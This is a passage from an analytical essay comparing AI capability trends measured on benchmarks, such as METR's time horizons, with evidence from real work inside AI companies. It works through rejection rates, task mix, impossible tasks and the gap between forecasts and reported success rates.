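These figures assume that AI caused the whole speed-up. Cotra would raise them because useful ideas become harder to find as research advances. Even so, the defensible slopes correspond to anything from a modest productivity gain to researchers working more than 20 times as fast.

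Anthropic could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing a numerical baseline, with the models and dates used to calculate it, before measuring the next year's progress. It would also need to keep using the same version of the index, since adding benchmarks can change old scores. The margin of error would remain, but nobody could change the threshold by choosing a different starting date.

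## Do trends measured on real work match those measured on benchmarks?

The slopes behind Anthropic's threshold come from benchmarks, as do nearly all the other capability trends described so far. A trend line describes the kinds of task it was measured on, but people often apply it to work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR was more cautious from the start, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* says in its abstract that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance is unclear.

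In a piece for METR, one of the chart's main authors lists several differences between METR's tasks and ordinary jobs. The tasks have well-defined goals and don't require knowledge of a large existing codebase. None involves going back and forth with a person, although most months-long projects require collaboration. AI companies also train on checkable tasks, so to avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the ones the companies use for training. The author considers this hard.

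Results on real work could differ from benchmark results in level, growth rate or both. Suppose the longest real tasks that models can handle are a tenth as long as the longest benchmark tasks they can handle, and that benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, the pace reported in November 2026. If horizons on real work double equally fast, they stay 12 months behind, and a forecaster only has to add a year to each date. If they double every seven months instead, the gap grows from 10-fold to about 94-fold in two years. Most of the available evidence is about the difference in level.

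### Time horizons in other fields

METR applied its method to other fields in 2025 and found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. In visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. Physical work was even further behind. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

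*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the creator of the WeirdML benchmark, estimates time horizons for 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. Nobody had timed people on these tasks, so the author asked four AI models how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%. The models' answers sometimes differed more than tenfold. The author's own estimates for three of the tasks, made before seeing the models' answers, were 3 to 8 times shorter.

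| Field | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks (TH1.1) | 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | doubles every 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| Mathematics | similar to software | exponential |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter than software | exponential |
| WeirdML, AI models' time estimates | 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | doubles every 4.8 months |
| WeirdML, adjusted to the author's estimates | 3 to 8 times shorter | doubles every 5.7 months |

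The levels vary enormously, but the doubling times, measured on only two of the benchmarks, are similar. If computer use improves as fast as software, a gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to a delay of about two years. WeirdML's agreement with METR modestly supports the growth rate, since the tasks are different and, as on METR's chart, a uniform error in the human times would barely affect the rate. But WeirdML's tasks, like METR's, are self-contained and scored by a program, so WeirdML can't show whether the trend holds outside benchmarks.

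WeirdML also gives a reason to expect trouble there. GPT-5 had shorter horizons for the highest scores than for the lower ones, even though the human time estimates should already have accounted for the extra difficulty. WeirdML's explanation is that some work takes people a long time because it needs a lot of routine code, which AI writes quickly, while other work needs little code but a clever idea. The horizon for a job therefore depends on how much of each it requires.

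On some real tasks, length may not predict success. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price should be a decent proxy for the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. METR's author still doesn't know why. A time horizon has no clear meaning where success doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

### Work that people mark

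Automated tests don't measure everything that matters in a software project. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that human maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They rejected them for poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

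Even a smaller rejection rate would greatly shorten a model's time horizon. Suppose maintainers reject 40% of the changes that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. A model must then pass the tests 83% of the time to get half of its work accepted. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the model reaches that pass rate on tasks of about 49 minutes, whereas its ordinary 50% horizon is 12 hours. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every length, the model would have no 50% horizon, because even perfect test results would get only half of its work accepted.

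Counting every rejected AI change as a failure exaggerates the practical loss. Maintainers reject people's code too, and a developer normally gets comments and tries again. Many style problems probably take minutes to fix, so a rejected change may still have saved most of the work. A fair comparison would put human changes through the same review and let both the humans and the AI revise.

The rejection rate is also of little use for estimating growth unless someone measures it for successive models. Suppose the share of changes that pass the tests rises from 40% to 80% in two years. If half of the passing changes are rejected throughout, the accepted share also doubles, from 20% to 40%. If the rejection rate falls from 60% to 40%, the accepted share triples, from 16% to 48%, and real progress is faster than the benchmark implies. If the rejection rate rises from 40% to 60% because the changes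 have become more ambitious, the accepted share grows only from 24% to 32%.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks with no tests to pass. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks matter for automating AI research because somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking before an agent can run the experiments.

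METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Such ratings can't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart they are. A verdict can also stay at "not useful" through a long period of improvement, just as all-or-nothing test scores can stay at zero. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short.

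### Tasks from inside the companies

The newest evidence comes from tasks that AI companies' employees gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how much the company's staff use coding agents, how researchers spend their time, and how outputs such as code and experiments have changed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help.

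Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Their average success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If a team's tasks were split evenly between the two kinds, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If only a quarter were training-run checks and the rest were complex inference coding, the same agents would succeed about 39% of the time.

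By a rough calculation, the 46% is well below what METR's results suggest. GPT-6 Astra can finish benchmark tasks that take about a working week (40 hours). If that is its 50% horizon and its success falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's, it should succeed on 83% of three-hour tasks. With the same decline, a model that succeeds on 46% of them would have a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours, roughly 17 times shorter. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's staff were using models about as strong as GPT-6 Astra, and the two sources determine task length differently.

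METR times skilled contractors who are new to the task, and notes that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster. If an OpenAI researcher can do in one hour what takes METR's contractors three, the same work counts as a one-hour task at OpenAI and a three-hour task at METR. That difference alone would reduce the gap from 17-fold to about 6-fold. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original, more easily checked suite, but people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

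An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can still be worth using. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. Delegating a task that will fail half the time can make sense when a failed attempt takes little of the researcher's time and is easy to spot. Other tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, according to METR, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to detect. METR adds that doubling a model's horizon does not double the amount of work it automates. Even if the model needs help half as often, the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take people longer to fix.

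### Naam's comparison

The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, set the companies' data beside the forecasts that people base on METR's chart. For OpenAI, Naam used the November post, and for Google, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison uses task lengths at 80% success and includes AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence:

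| Estimate of task length at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's figure | Compared with Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| From benchmarks, for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| From the AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| From benchmarks, for the frontier on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing the frontier estimate of 26.7 hours by 133 for OpenAI and by 177 for Google gives about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The 12-minute figure is consistent with the 46% that Udinmwen reports, because a model with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and Opus 4.6's gradual curve would have an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes.

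Naam credits the forecasters with often being "stunningly accurate" before companies published data from real work, and doesn't accuse them of bad faith. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that forecasters should now update their forecasts based on what happens when the work is messy.

The benchmark side of the comparison is an estimate, because Naam converts ECI scores into METR time horizons using a line fitted to models that had both measurements. Ho and colleagues also converted ECI scores into time horizons. One objection Naam discusses is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure for this.

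In their results, a year of progress adds about 13 ECI points and multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles with every 4.4 points. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If 80% horizons follow the same relationship, the conversion would have to be off by 22 points, or more than a year and a half of progress, to explain the whole gap. An error that large seems implausible for models with well-measured scores, but an error of 4 or 5 points would be enough to double or halve the ratio.

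METR's newer measurements allow another check of the 33-fold ratio to 12 minutes, which implies a benchmark estimate of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's own model. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve shaped like Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon would be about 4 hours, which lowers the ratio to 20. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in 80% horizons, which METR's own alternative curves sometimes doubled.

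The frontier estimate is harder to accept. With the same curve, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, almost seven working weeks. Even a much steeper curve, with an 80% horizon half as long as the 50% horizon, gives 53 hours. Both figures exceed the estimate in METR's November update, which was about one working week for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. The 133-fold and 177-fold ratios also compare the best model from any company with whatever OpenAI's and Google's staff were using. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference in models, which makes the ratios of 33 and 41 better evidence about real work.

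### Is Anthropic the exception?

Even if Anthropic is far ahead, its lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with benchmark estimates for those same models. Anthropic's employees might get much better results from their own models, but the lead in capability would have to be very large to bring their results up to the benchmark estimate. The frontier estimate was about four times the estimate for OpenAI's model, which is two doublings, or seven months of progress at METR's latest pace. Closing a 33-fold gap at that pace would take 18 months.

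Outsiders can't measure Anthropic's gap directly because the company hasn't published comparable data on its employees' tasks. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. Agents can speed up research by doing many short pieces of it, so METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is compatible with a low success rate on messy tasks.

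### Tasks that nobody could have done

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. An employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work that can't. METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them, but real work always includes some. They set an upper limit on success at every task length, and the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to that limit. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on feasible tasks and Opus 4.6's curve, the arithmetic gives:

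| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| 5% | 34 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10% | 28 hours | 75 minutes |
| 15% | 22 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 17 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of ten. If 20% are impossible, a perfect model would only just reach 80%, and a real one never would. A model that is excellent at every feasible task could therefore have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, so the ratio of 33 is weak evidence about ability unless the company has removed the impossible tasks.

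Impossible tasks are a much weaker explanation for OpenAI's 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks. A model that should succeed on 83% of them would still succeed on 71% if 15% were impossible. To bring that down to 46%, about 45% of the tasks would have to be impossible. Some of the shortfall must have other causes, such as vague instructions, missing context or differences in how METR and OpenAI time tasks. Impossible tasks can greatly widen the gap at 80% success without explaining the gap at 50%.

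### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's most important claim for forecasting is that real-work horizons also grow more slowly. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's horizon at 80% success lengthened far less than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If this continued for years, the error in forecasts based on benchmarks would grow each year, and moving their dates back wouldn't fix them.

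Four months is a short window, however. At METR's latest pace, a horizon grows by a factor of only 2.2 in that time, and a modest change in the tasks can hide that growth. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15%, the 80% horizon in the table would drop from 75 minutes to 24, more than cancelling four months of progress. Employees might well attempt more doubtful ideas as agents become cheaper and more capable.

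People also change which feasible tasks they delegate. Suppose that in June agents succeed at 90% of routine two-hour tasks and 30% of difficult ones, and that employees give them four routine tasks for every difficult one. The overall success rate is 78%. By October the agents have improved to 95% and 45%, and employees trust them with equal numbers of both. The overall rate falls to 70%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task. METR's suite avoids this problem between revisions by giving every model the same tasks.

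A real difference in growth is still plausible. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to work whose results are harder to check. METR's ratings for designing evaluations improved within a year, but that improvement can't be compared with a doubling time in hours. A company could produce much better evidence by keeping a fixed sample of its employees' past tasks, including the failures, and running each new model on it. The company would have to keep the tasks out of its training data and have people judge the results by the same standard each time.
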